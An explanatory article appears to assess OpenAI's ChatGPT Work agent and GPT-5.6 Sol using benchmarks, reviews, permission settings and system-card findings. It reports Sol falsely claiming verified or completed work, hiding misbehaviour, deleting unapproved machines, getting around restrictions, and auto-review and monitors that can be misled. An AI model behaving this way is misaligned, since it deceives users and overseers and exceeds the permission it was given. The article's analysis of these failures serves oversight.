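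METR based its overall judgement on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and could not fully automate AI research. METR also saw Sol conceal misbehaviour, which OpenAI had seen in its own monitoring. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this, and said it might worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

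METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. According to METR, both sides understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. METR also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the evaluation shouldn't be mistaken for formal oversight. The report opens with a record rate of cheating, so it doesn't look as if OpenAI toned it down, but because of the agreement outsiders can't tell whether anything is missing.

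### From software tasks to office work

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so someone new to the project can do them. Much office work depends on things only insiders know, such as which of three spreadsheets the finance director trusts. METR therefore compares its human times with those of a new hire or an outside contractor, who would need longer than an experienced colleague. A weekly report that takes an experienced employee two hours might take a newcomer all day, and the formula should use the newcomer's time. Plugins may help the agent by letting it search Slack for what a newcomer would have to ask, provided somebody wrote it down.

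The result is also harder to judge. An automatic test can show whether code works, but no such test exists for a briefing that a director will read before a negotiation. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It also found that time horizons in other fields were growing at similar rates from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude. So nobody can convert Sol's 11.3 hours of software work into an equivalent figure for work on budgets or slide decks.

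### How errors add up

Long jobs are hard even for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. If a job has 100 steps that must all be right, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of getting the whole job right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in a model could greatly lengthen the jobs it can do. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step job. At 99.9%, the job can be 693 steps long for the same chance. A user would hardly notice the difference on a five-step job.

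This calculation assumes that errors are never fixed, but agents do check their work. In the budget example, the agent found the duplicate invoice by using the accounting system's closing total. If an agent that is 99% reliable per step catches and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the agent's chance of finishing the 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%. Checking takes time, so some of the hours an agent spends on a project may be needed to make the result usable.

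Checks work best when the agent can compare its results with a known figure, like a closing total. If it has misunderstood the request, it can still answer the wrong question with figures that agree perfectly. METR (2026) saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On an open-ended research task, the model also focused on poorly chosen measures of success.

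The measured benefit of checking can also be small. An eWEEK article (2026) on METR's test of Sol describes a study of Leni, a business agent that beat its underlying model by 11 percentage points on a spreadsheet test and by about 15 on a test called GAIA. Checking alone contributed 1.5 points. The study had one author and covered one system, so another agent might gain more.

The calculation also assumes that errors occur at random at each step. If that were true, tasks of the same length would all have similar odds of success, and repeated runs of one task would often end differently. GPT-5's repeated runs mostly ended the same way, which suggests that many of its failures came from something about the task that the model could not handle. Multiplying 99% by itself probably underestimates the chance of success on a job well within an agent's abilities, but a job with one step beyond the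 agent will fail however reliable the other 99 are.

### Newer models and OpenAI's own research tasks

Even before Sol, METR's suite could no longer measure the best models well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 5 hours and its successor Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 by METR's standard method. By the same method, Sol was behind Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put at 16 hours or more.

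METR gave no figure for Mythos 5 because it could not establish an upper limit, even with 38 of its hardest tasks. METR (2026) wrote that the newer Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. It thought the newer model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without first reasoning in writing. This isn't comparable to Sol's 11.3 hours, because Sol could reason and use tools for as long as METR's limits allowed.

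On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. If office work follows the same pattern, ChatGPT Work will get better at reconciling accounts sooner than at deciding what a board paper should recommend.

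Two days earlier, OpenAI had published *Research acceleration* (2026), with figures on jobs its own researchers hand to agents in their daily work. These tasks are in one way more relevant to ChatGPT Work than METR's suite, because nobody designed them as a test. In October, agents completed without any human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Some ChatGPT Work users hand over jobs at least that long.

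If the two groups represent tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula converts their success rates to a rough time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is quick progress, but the October horizon is still far below those that leading models had reached on METR's tasks months earlier.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He cites an estimate that the leading model of early September would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours, a figure extrapolated from other benchmark scores and not measured by METR. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the task length at which OpenAI's agents reached 80% in practice, which implies a length of about 12 minutes. The ratio falls to 33 when he compares the same models. Part of the gap may arise because researchers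 give their agents some impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses.

OpenAI's figures may also make the progress look faster than it was. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the researchers may have learned which jobs to hand over while the models were improving. Success depended heavily on the type of job. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. These percentages aren't the odds of success for a budget or a presentation, though success rates probably vary similarly between types of office job.

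Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how the research institute Epoch AI tried six newer models on its own everyday work. None did as well as Epoch would expect of an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two models OpenAI now directs ChatGPT Work users to.

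## When a document, spreadsheet or presentation counts as finished

OpenAI says ChatGPT Work can turn a goal into "finished work", but OpenAI did not define the phrase in its launch announcement. A buyer could reasonably call a file finished if it meets four conditions:

- The figures are right, and a reader can trace each one to its source.
- The file follows the organisation's template.
- Nothing the recipient needs is missing.
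- A person can check it in less time than doing the job would take.

A file can look finished and fail most of these. If the agent in the budget example had missed that the agency invoice appeared twice, the analyst would have received the same neat spreadsheet and slides, but with an overspend of $72,000 instead of $58,000. Tidiness is much weaker evidence of care from an agent than from a colleague, because an agent can format a wrong table as easily as a right one.

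Demonstrations have the same weakness. *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch*, from the newsletter firesidealpha, describes how OpenAI's presenters gave the agent three open browser tabs and a folder of documents, including user interviews and a security review, and asked for a presentation in the company's usual template. An audience can see whether the slides match a template, but not whether they leave out a serious finding from the security review.

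### The scores OpenAI published

OpenAI supported its claims about professional work with benchmark scores, and Sol beat the previous model, GPT-5.5, on each of these tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks in 55 fields | 46.9% | 52.7% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce work files such as documents and spreadsheets | 1,494 Elo | 1,748 Elo |
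| Management Consulting Tasks | OpenAI's internal consulting tasks | 31.3% | 43.2% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer professional questions about PDF documents | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 47.5% | 62.6% |
| AutomationBench | Follow business procedures across several apps | 12.9% | 18.1% |

The consulting test is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI published the scores without the tasks or the grading rules. Sol's least flattering result was a score below 20% on AutomationBench, which covers the kind of work that plugins are for.

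GDPval-AA is the benchmark closest to what ChatGPT Work sells, because the model has to produce files. Its tasks come from GDPval, a collection covering 44 occupations, in which a task takes an expert seven hours on average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, in which a panel of judges compares two models' files for each of 220 tasks. The results become Elo ratings, as in chess. By the usual Elo formula, Sol's lead of 254 points over GPT-5.5 means the judges would prefer its file about 81% of the time. That is a big improvement, but the ratings only rank files against each other, so the better of two spreadsheets can still have the wrong total.

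OpenAI gave no score for slides. It said that GPT-5.6 was much better at following templates, and showed one example in which it kept parts of the master slide that GPT-5.5 had dropped. Independent testing gives some support to the claim about appearance. According to Artificial Analysis, AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, grades presentation separately from analysis and from whether the model followed instructions and reached the right conclusions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Sol had the highest presentation score of any model but came second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.

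GDP.pdf is much stricter. Its 100 documents run to 4,592 pages, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion the experts wrote for it. Artificial Analysis measured a pass rate of 28.2% for Sol, slightly below OpenAI's figure, and 33.2% for Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra. Many of the failed answers may have been mostly right, but the strict rule suits this kind of question because a lawyer who asks which exclusions apply to a policy needs all of them.

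### Independent tests of whole jobs

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can carry a project from the first brief to the final handover. Its 150 subtasks come from 11 real projects, including a refinancing, an audit and a set of legal contracts, which the researchers reconstructed with 13 experts. New documents and client feedback arrive during the work, and the agent has to build on its own earlier files, including any mistakes in them.

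Sol, running in Codex, scored 63.7 out of 100 for its final packages. The best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 65.0 but took about five times as long. Sol reached 90 points on only 36% of the subtasks, and Opus 5 on 50%.

All seven systems scored lower on the final package than on the subtasks, by between 11.3 and 18.5 points. The audit shows how this happens. After a review, Sol corrected the summary to say that nobody had verified whether the records were complete, but left a detailed workpaper that contradicted it by claiming that the sample was complete. In a different project, another model wrote a corrected payment into its change note but kept calculating with the old amount, so anyone who read only the note would have thought the problem was solved.

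The systems also scored higher for covering the request than for producing useful work. Completeness was the highest-scoring quality for every system, averaging 75.8, while usability averaged 54.4. The typical package could therefore look finished because it had most of the expected contents, but the recipient could not fully rely on it for the intended work.

The grader was Sol's sister model Luna, which might have graded it leniently. To check, Liu and colleagues had experts judge Sol's final files on three projects, and the experts agreed with Luna on 93% of 478 decisions. A bigger limitation is that there were only 11 projects and the clients were simulated. A real client might have noticed the contradiction in the audit and asked about it.

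The results for spreadsheets are worse. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested models on 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with a complete workbook or data file. Another AI model, which could open the file, graded each answer, and an answer had to meet every criterion to pass. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and no OpenAI model passed more than 25%.

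In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to list the codes a medical survey used for housebound patients. It gave three correct codes and missed five. In another, it recommended two products as ready, although a different tab showed that only one had clearance. It also stated that the workbook did not contain the information it had missed. That mistake would be particularly hard to catch, because a user who believed the statement would have no reason to check the workbook.

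These figures probably exaggerate how often the models fail at ordinary spreadsheet work, because the professionals started from workflows in which AI models had already failed them. The test also graded only the written answer, so it did not measure whether a model can build a good spreadsheet.

*OfficeTown* (2026) reports more encouraging results for the newer models. On 406 office tasks, Sol passed 33.5% on the first attempt and GPT-6 Astra passed 74.4%. The test draws on feedback from 71 experts, but its tasks were edited to be self-contained, so they leave out the search for the right file, which takes up much of an office job. The cheaper Terra passed 39.4%, more than Sol, so a more expensive model isn't necessarily better at everyday tasks.

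Astra's results on the two tests are hard to combine into one estimate. It is clearly better than Sol but still misses things in large workbooks. The scores don't include the time a person would need to check the result, and none comes from ChatGPT Work itself, though Codex, which was used in DeliverBench, is closely related.

### Customer stories

OpenAI's case studies do come from the product in use. At Zapier, whose software connects other companies' apps, the marketing department used ChatGPT Work to review thousands of sales leads a month. According to Angela Ferrante, who runs enterprise marketing there, the agent traced customers' contacts with the company, found where follow-ups had broken down and built a weekly dashboard for executives. OpenAI says this revealed "seven figures in potential sales". Some of those customers may never have intended to buy, so the figure doesn't measure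 revenue. It would be more useful to know how many of the flagged leads became sales, compared with a similar group that the sales team had found in its usual way.

Virgin Atlantic used the agent to compare its digital services with competitors'. Staff supplied a structured list of customer journeys, and ChatGPT Work went through the rival versions and produced a dataset showing where the airline was ahead or behind. OpenAI's product page quotes Nathan Bolt, the airline's head of digital products, as saying that a cycle that normally takes weeks now takes hours. Those weeks can include a lot of waiting, so the saving in working time may be much smaller. Bolt gives no error rate. If the agent had misread one competitor's refund process, the airline might have invested in fixing its own process when it was already better than the rival's.

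The third case is the faster month-end close that OpenAI reports for its own finance team. This is perhaps the most believable of the three, because accountants have closing totals to check against and usually discover mistakes in a later month. That also makes the claim fairly easy to test. OpenAI could have closed some accounts with the agent and similar ones without it, then counted the hours and later corrections for each, but it published no such comparison.

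OpenAI also chose which customers to quote, so it could have filled the page with similar quotations even if only 5% of pilot projects had gone very well and the rest had failed.

### What reviewers found

Independent reviewers do report failures. The most detailed account is *Vibe Check* (Parrott, 2026), from the online publication Every, which had early access from OpenAI but says OpenAI had no input on the review. It describes a job that Arielle Shipper, Every's head of operations, gave to three models. They had to find an email, reconcile its 46 attached data files with an existing spreadsheet, and analyse the result.

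Sol found the email, identified missing information and asked seven questions, each with a recommended answer. It then produced a usable first version. GPT-5.5 asked where the email was, although Shipper had named the sender, and its first attempt was unusable. Claude Fable 5 asked her to move the files to Google Drive first. But Shipper later caught a serious calculation error by Sol in an analysis of ChatGPT usage data, and she said she would have to rebuild her trust in Sol.

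Every's other trials also had mixed results. Mike Taylor, who runs its technology consulting, had Sol make a PowerPoint presentation, and it chose its own design instead of fitting the content into Every's template. Parrott counts this as good judgement, but a company that insists on its template would have to send the slides back. On Every's writing test, Sol came last of six models, partly because its introduction to an article left out names and reporting from the source material. It did much better on promotional emails, where somebody had already decided on the audience and the offer.

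Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, asked ChatGPT Work to help him prepare a seminar. In about ten minutes it produced a range of teaching materials that he thought would have taken a person a couple of hours. He called this impressive but said he wouldn't use the presentation, so the agent saved him less than two hours, unless the unused slides gave him ideas.

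Mollick had a better result with the proofs of his new book, which had already been professionally edited. Sol, running in Codex, worked for 30 minutes, checked 195 references and returned pages of notes in which he could find no errors, though he complained that it was too nitpicky. The notes were easy to check because each made a specific claim about a text he had written himself.

Graham Barlow tried ChatGPT Work on household jobs for TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT’s new Work mode my most annoying life-admin tasks*. He liked the holiday plan, which stayed within his budget, and found a weekly family schedule the most useful. He spent a long time getting his bills and bank data into ChatGPT for a household budget. He was happy with the resulting overview of his spending but doesn't report checking its figures against the bills.

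Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of short user reports in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. One user got a fairly competent plan for a complicated set of flights, a task GPT-5.5 had failed badly. Another found that Sol couldn't interpret his annual solar electricity bill, which Fable explained perfectly. Riley Goodside, who tests language models, asked Sol to read random scribbles as handwriting. Sol reliably invented a text, while Fable answered that it couldn't read them. Anyone who gives the agent scanned receipts should probably compare the amounts with the originals.

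Every's *How GPT-5.6 Changes Knowledge Work* calls GPT-5.6 the first model its author could rely on to run whole cycles of work, with a person approving the decisions it proposed. The newer GPT-6 Astra also impressed Every's staff with its writing and designs, but *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* warns that "a beautiful first result isn’t always a finished product", and that Astra tended to add unnecessary text and interface elements.

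### Mollick's objection

Mollick mainly criticizes the agents built around the models, more than GPT-5.6 itself. SmarterX's *OpenAI Just Split ChatGPT in Two and Confused Everyone* quotes him as saying that products like ChatGPT Work and Anthropic's Claude Cowork "remain very software brained", meaning that they treat the final product as what matters. He argues that in much office work, the research and the rejected alternatives matter as much as the file. He gave Google's NotebookLM the same question and 70 files, and it showed how it had reached its answer.

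In Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*, he still says that Sol and Fable are the only choices for work where better intelligence matters. One could also reply that ChatGPT Work does show its process. Barlow liked being able to watch it work and see its sources. For some jobs, the process hardly matters. If a reconciliation matches the bank statement and the closing total, few managers will ask which alternatives the agent considered.

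But the criticism holds for most other documents. Every's engineering co-lead, Andrey Galko, often had to work backwards to find out what Sol had tried and decided. In the DeliverBench audit, all seven systems addressed the reviewer's comments directly, but only four carried the changes through and only one passed the check on tracing them across files. A live view of the agent's browsing won't help a director who has to defend a recommendation to enter the Spanish market a week later and needs to know why the agent rejected Portugal.

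100 School's *Should you trust ChatGPT with your entire workflow?* suggests asking for a one-page log with every result. The log would list the main sources, anything the agent ignored or couldn't open, its assumptions, the decisions it made without asking, and whatever a person still needs to check. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing. But because the agent writes the log as well as the result, and OpenAI has found cases of its models falsely claiming to have completed work, the log is best used as a guide to where to look for problems.

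### When checking costs more than the agent saves

Whether an agent saves time depends on how long a person spends briefing it, checking the result and repairing failures. It saves time on average when

s + c + (1 − p) × r < t

Here t is the time a person would need to do the job, s the time to set up the task, c the time to check the result, p the chance that the result is usable, and r the time to repair it if it isn't. The agent's running time doesn't count, as long as the person can do something else meanwhile.

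Suppose the budget job takes the analyst six hours. She needs 20 minutes to brief the agent and an hour to check its files. If the files are unusable, she starts again from scratch, so r equals t. The agent therefore saves time whenever p is greater than (s + c) / t, which is 80 minutes divided by 360, or 22%. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, she spends about two and a half hours on average instead of six.

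If checking takes two hours, the agent has to succeed 39% of the time to break even. Sol scored highly on 36% of subtasks in DeliverBench. At that rate, the analyst would lose about ten minutes per job. This estimate is pessimistic because many files that score below 90 need only a few corrections. If a typical repair took an hour, she would save about three hours.

Small jobs leave less time for checking the agent's work. If a job takes 15 minutes by hand and briefing the agent takes three, a 12-minute check means no time is saved, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

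Whether a quicker check saves time overall depends on how much work a missed error creates. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time, an hour's check catches 90% of the bad results, and a ten-minute skim catches half. If a missed error creates 40 hours of work for the company, the expected total is about 3.2 hours per job with the full check and 5.1 with the skim, so saving 50 minutes of checking adds nearly two hours. But if a missed error creates only an hour of work, as it might in a rough internal draft, the skim is better, at 1.2 hours against 2.4 for the full check.

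These calculations assume the analyst's own work is perfect, which is unfair to the agent. Garre and colleagues note that errors are common in spreadsheets generally, so a full comparison would also count the mistakes she makes and misses.

The time a check takes depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In the medical survey, all three codes Astra listed were correct, so a reviewer who looked them up would have finished quickly and found nothing wrong. To find the five missing codes, she would have had to search the whole data dictionary, which was the original job. Similarly, Mollick could confirm the errors Sol had found in the proofs of his book, but to find the ones it had missed, he would have to read the book again.

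Spot checks can catch wrong entries, but less often than people may expect. If 2% of the entries in a table are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, checking 20 entries has a 33% chance of finding at least one error. Checking 100 raises that to 87%. Checking a closing total, where one exists, is much faster.

The checker's experience in the subject also matters. In One Useful Thing, Mollick describes a study of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which experience in the subject mattered more to success than the user's profession. By the formula, beginners seem to gain the most from an agent, because the job would take them so long to do themselves. But they are also the least likely to notice an implausible figure, so part of their apparent saving may come from errors they don't catch.

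## Permission, approval and actions the user did not ask for

A user who checks a finished spreadsheet can catch a wrong total, but can't recall an email the agent sent to a client along the way. The user has to set limits on actions like that before the work starts.

Authorising an agent means deciding which actions it may take on the user's behalf and which need approval first. People do this with human assistants without stating most of the limits. An assistant asked to book a table at a restaurant knows he may phone the restaurant but may not pay the deposit with a colleague's credit card. An agent has less of this background knowledge, so more of the limits have to come from settings and explicit instructions.

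### Access, permission and approval

Access is what the agent can reach, for example a mailbox or a folder. Permission is what it may do there, such as reading messages but not sending them. Approval is consent to one action, such as sending this email to this client.

In the budget example, the analyst might connect her Gmail account, let the agent read messages freely, and require it to ask before sending anything. If it drafts a question to the agency about the duplicate invoice, she sees the draft and decides whether to send it. Her approval covers only that email, so the agent would have to ask again before emailing the agency's bank.

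Access sets the outer limit. An agent with no connection to the payroll system can't change anyone's salary, however badly it misreads a request. Permission only governs what happens inside that limit, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing an app's permission does not disconnect the app. The page lists four settings for connected apps, though not every account or app offers all of them:

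- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** it reads freely but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** it also makes low-risk changes without asking.
- **Allow all actions:** it does everything the app supports without asking.

The standard account-wide menu doesn't include the last option, but a user may find it for a single app or account. Administrators may see other labels, such as "Important actions". Under that label, ChatGPT asks before taking actions that OpenAI says could have a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT.

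With the third setting, ChatGPT judges which actions are low-risk. OpenAI says that actions that may need more review include sending a message, editing or deleting a file, changing who can see something, and buying anything. ChatGPT may refuse some requests without offering the user a choice.

When ChatGPT Work does ask for permission, it shows a card with the app and the proposed action. The user can decline or allow the action once. On some personal accounts, the card also has an "Always allow" button, which grants standing permission. Users may well click it without much thought because it appears when they most want to get on with the job.

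Tasks on the user's own computer have different controls. The desktop app runs the agent in a sandbox that limits which files and network resources it can use. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") recommends starting in a mode where the agent can edit files in the current workspace and run routine commands, but must ask before using the internet or going beyond the workspace. In a second mode, auto-review answers those requests. The third, full access, lets the agent edit any file on the computer and use the network without approval. Users have to enable the second and third modes in the settings before choosing them.

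The recommended mode protects files outside the workspace much better than those inside it. If the analyst opens her whole finance folder as the workspace, the agent can change last month's accounts without asking. OpenAI advises people to grant access only to the files a task needs, and she could go further by giving the agent copies of those files.

A task that starts when an email arrives is still subject to the usual approval requirements, so if the user is away, it may wait until they return. Someone who talks to Work on a phone still has to approve actions on the screen, because Work doesn't accept spoken approval on phones.

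### Auto-review and the cost of asking

If an agent never asks for approval, the user has no control until the job is over, but an agent that asks about everything is hardly worth delegating to. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 agent actions needed to cross the sandbox boundary. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted someone. At ten seconds per answer, responding would have taken two hours, and about 99% of the requests should have been approved.

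Asking for approval more often can leave the user with less control, because few people would read the 700th request as carefully as the first. According to Trębacz and colleagues, some users switch to full access, while others approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command that starts with "python", which covers almost any program an agent might write.

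Auto-review gives the decision to a second agent. OpenAI says this reviewer receives the planned action and the recent context. It considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage, then approves the action or denies it with a reason. In the snapshot, it approved 713 requests and denied seven. The working agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so it interrupted users three times instead of 720.

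The case for using a separate agent as the reviewer is that the working agent is trying to finish the task, so it has a reason to treat the boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer has no task to finish. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that only the reviewer changes, and that the working agent keeps the same sandbox limits on files and network use.

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on invented cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and it denied 90.3% of them. If that rate held in the snapshot, and all seven denials were correct, the reviewer would have let through slightly less than one harmful action in 10,000. But real cases may be harder to spot than invented ones, and the reviewer did not check the 9,280 actions that stayed inside the sandbox. OpenAI's testers also misled it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues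 say nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security.

These figures come from programming work in spring 2026, when the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking. For ChatGPT Work, OpenAI promised that its most advanced models would review important actions involving connected tools, which should help stop the agent sharing sensitive information without authorisation. The launch post calls this "another layer of protection". In the desktop app, however, the mode of the same name makes decisions the user would otherwise make. Turning it on takes some control away from users who would have read every request, but it probably makes those who would have approved everything safer.

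### Does the model ask, and does it spare other people's work?

When the agent operates a computer by clicking, the model itself has to recognise when a click will, for example, pay an invoice. OpenAI therefore trains its models to follow a confirmation policy, which ChatGPT supplies in the standing instructions the model reads before the user's request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the models' safety tests, scores how well the models follow this policy. It also scores whether the agent can do its task without overwriting a user's changes and data, which OpenAI plants in the agent's working environment for the test. A perfect score is 1.00.

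| Test | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: financial transactions | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Confirmation: high-stakes communication | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Confirmation: general | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Avoids overwriting the user's data | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoids overwriting and completes the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

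The confirmation scores hardly changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the system card before the models' general release, reads the general score as the share of risky actions for which the model checks with the user first, and writes that an employee who did this 93% of the time "does not inspire confidence". If that reading is right and each case is independent, Sol would have about a 52% chance of skipping at least one check in ten such actions, and about an 18% chance in ten payments. Both figures would be too high if the test was designed to be difficult, but they are still a good reason not to leave a company card logged in on a computer that the agent controls.

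Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on overwriting, failing to protect the data in 17% of cases compared with 12%. Mowshowitz calls this "a scary place to see performance going backwards". OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful but relied on training for GPT-5.6, which may explain part of the drop. The two models tie in the last row because Sol was slightly better at finishing the task correctly when it left the data alone.

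Terra, which Free and Go users got at launch, failed to protect the data 19% of the time, and Luna failed 27% of the time. A similar failure in an office would be the agent undoing a colleague's corrections to two slides, made while it was still working on the presentation.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A test can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but users also want to know how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company estimates this. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then grades the replacements for particular kinds of misbehaviour. If 200 out of 100,000 contain a false claim, OpenAI predicts roughly that rate after release and can check the prediction later.

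One advantage of replaying real conversations is that the model is unlikely to recognise them as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all traditional test material as tests.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) checked such predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several models. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the method might predict 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

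Of the 20 kinds, "misrepresenting work completion" matters a great deal to anyone who delegates work. Williams and colleagues define it as claiming to have completed a task or answered a question without having done so. GPT-5.4 did this in about 259 of every 100,000 replies. OpenAI predicted that Sol would do it about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT conversations.

The change is smaller than the method's typical error, but OpenAI got the figure by comparing two simulations, so errors that affect both models equally should largely cancel out. OpenAI used a loose test of statistical significance, under which one comparison in ten would look significant by chance, and did not correct for making several comparisons. The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

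The improvement was measured in chat conversations from before ChatGPT Work was released. The system card's simulation left out conversations that contained more than text, and the study by Williams and colleagues excluded file attachments, Enterprise accounts and Codex, so neither covers much of what people do with ChatGPT Work. In chat, a false claim of completion might concern a paragraph that the user can read at once, but an agent's claim to have checked 46 files takes much longer to verify.

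### Severity 3 in OpenAI's own coding work

OpenAI ran a second simulation using its employees' programming sessions with Codex, in which Sol did worse than GPT-5.5. Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent uses tools. OpenAI could not safely run an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it would delete things, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. That model drew on the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only connections to data.

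A monitoring model then graded everything the agent did in response to the user's last message in each session, on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Most of the misbehaviour was low-severity, such as overstating confidence or success. Severity 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. The system card's examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, switching off monitoring systems, and uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has not seen Sol take any.

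Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. The most common kind was getting around restrictions. Transformer gives its rate as 0.00251, or about one in 400, based on OpenAI's chart. The total rate for all severity 3 actions must be higher.

OpenAI calls the absolute rates low, while Mowshowitz thinks one in 400 is "kind of a lot". Both descriptions are defensible, because the number of such actions depends on how much people use the agent. At that rate, an employee who sent the agent four messages a day would see two or three in a working year, and a company with 1,000 such employees would have about ten every day. OpenAI graded single turns, although Mowshowitz and Transformer both describe the figure as a share of coding tasks. A long task can have many turns, and if all turns carried the same risk, a ten-turn task would have a 2.5% chance of at least one such action.

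OpenAI tested the simulator by asking Sol to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. Sol chose the simulated session 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so it could sometimes tell them apart. Any remaining difference between real and simulated sessions could matter, because Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead a model to misbehave. A simulator that produced too many failures would make both models look worse than they are. The comparison between the models is therefore more trustworthy than the rates, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company.

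Mowshowitz thinks 0.25% is something of a lower bound, since users don't always find out what happened. This objection doesn't quite fit the chart, because a monitoring model did the grading without relying on users' complaints. He is more convincing when he worries that the monitor, which judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, could miss a model that does harm without first writing down anything suspicious. A monitor that read only the reasoning would also have missed a problem OpenAI found in a separate test with impossible coding tasks, where Sol's reasoning sometimes included a plan to disclose a failure but its final answer presented unverified work as complete.

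### Three cases

An agent acts beyond the request when, in pursuit of the user's goal, it takes an action that the user neither asked for nor would have expected. The system card summarises three incidents from Sol's use inside OpenAI that are useful tests of this definition.

In the first, a user authorised Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

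This clearly fits the definition. The user had approved the deletion of three named machines, and Sol treated that as approval to delete any three machines. Deleting machine 1 would also have done damage if it had held a colleague's only copy of something, but the agent would have been following instructions and the mistake would have been the user's.

In the second case, Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. When someone challenged it, Sol found that the program had been given the known answer and had never calculated it.

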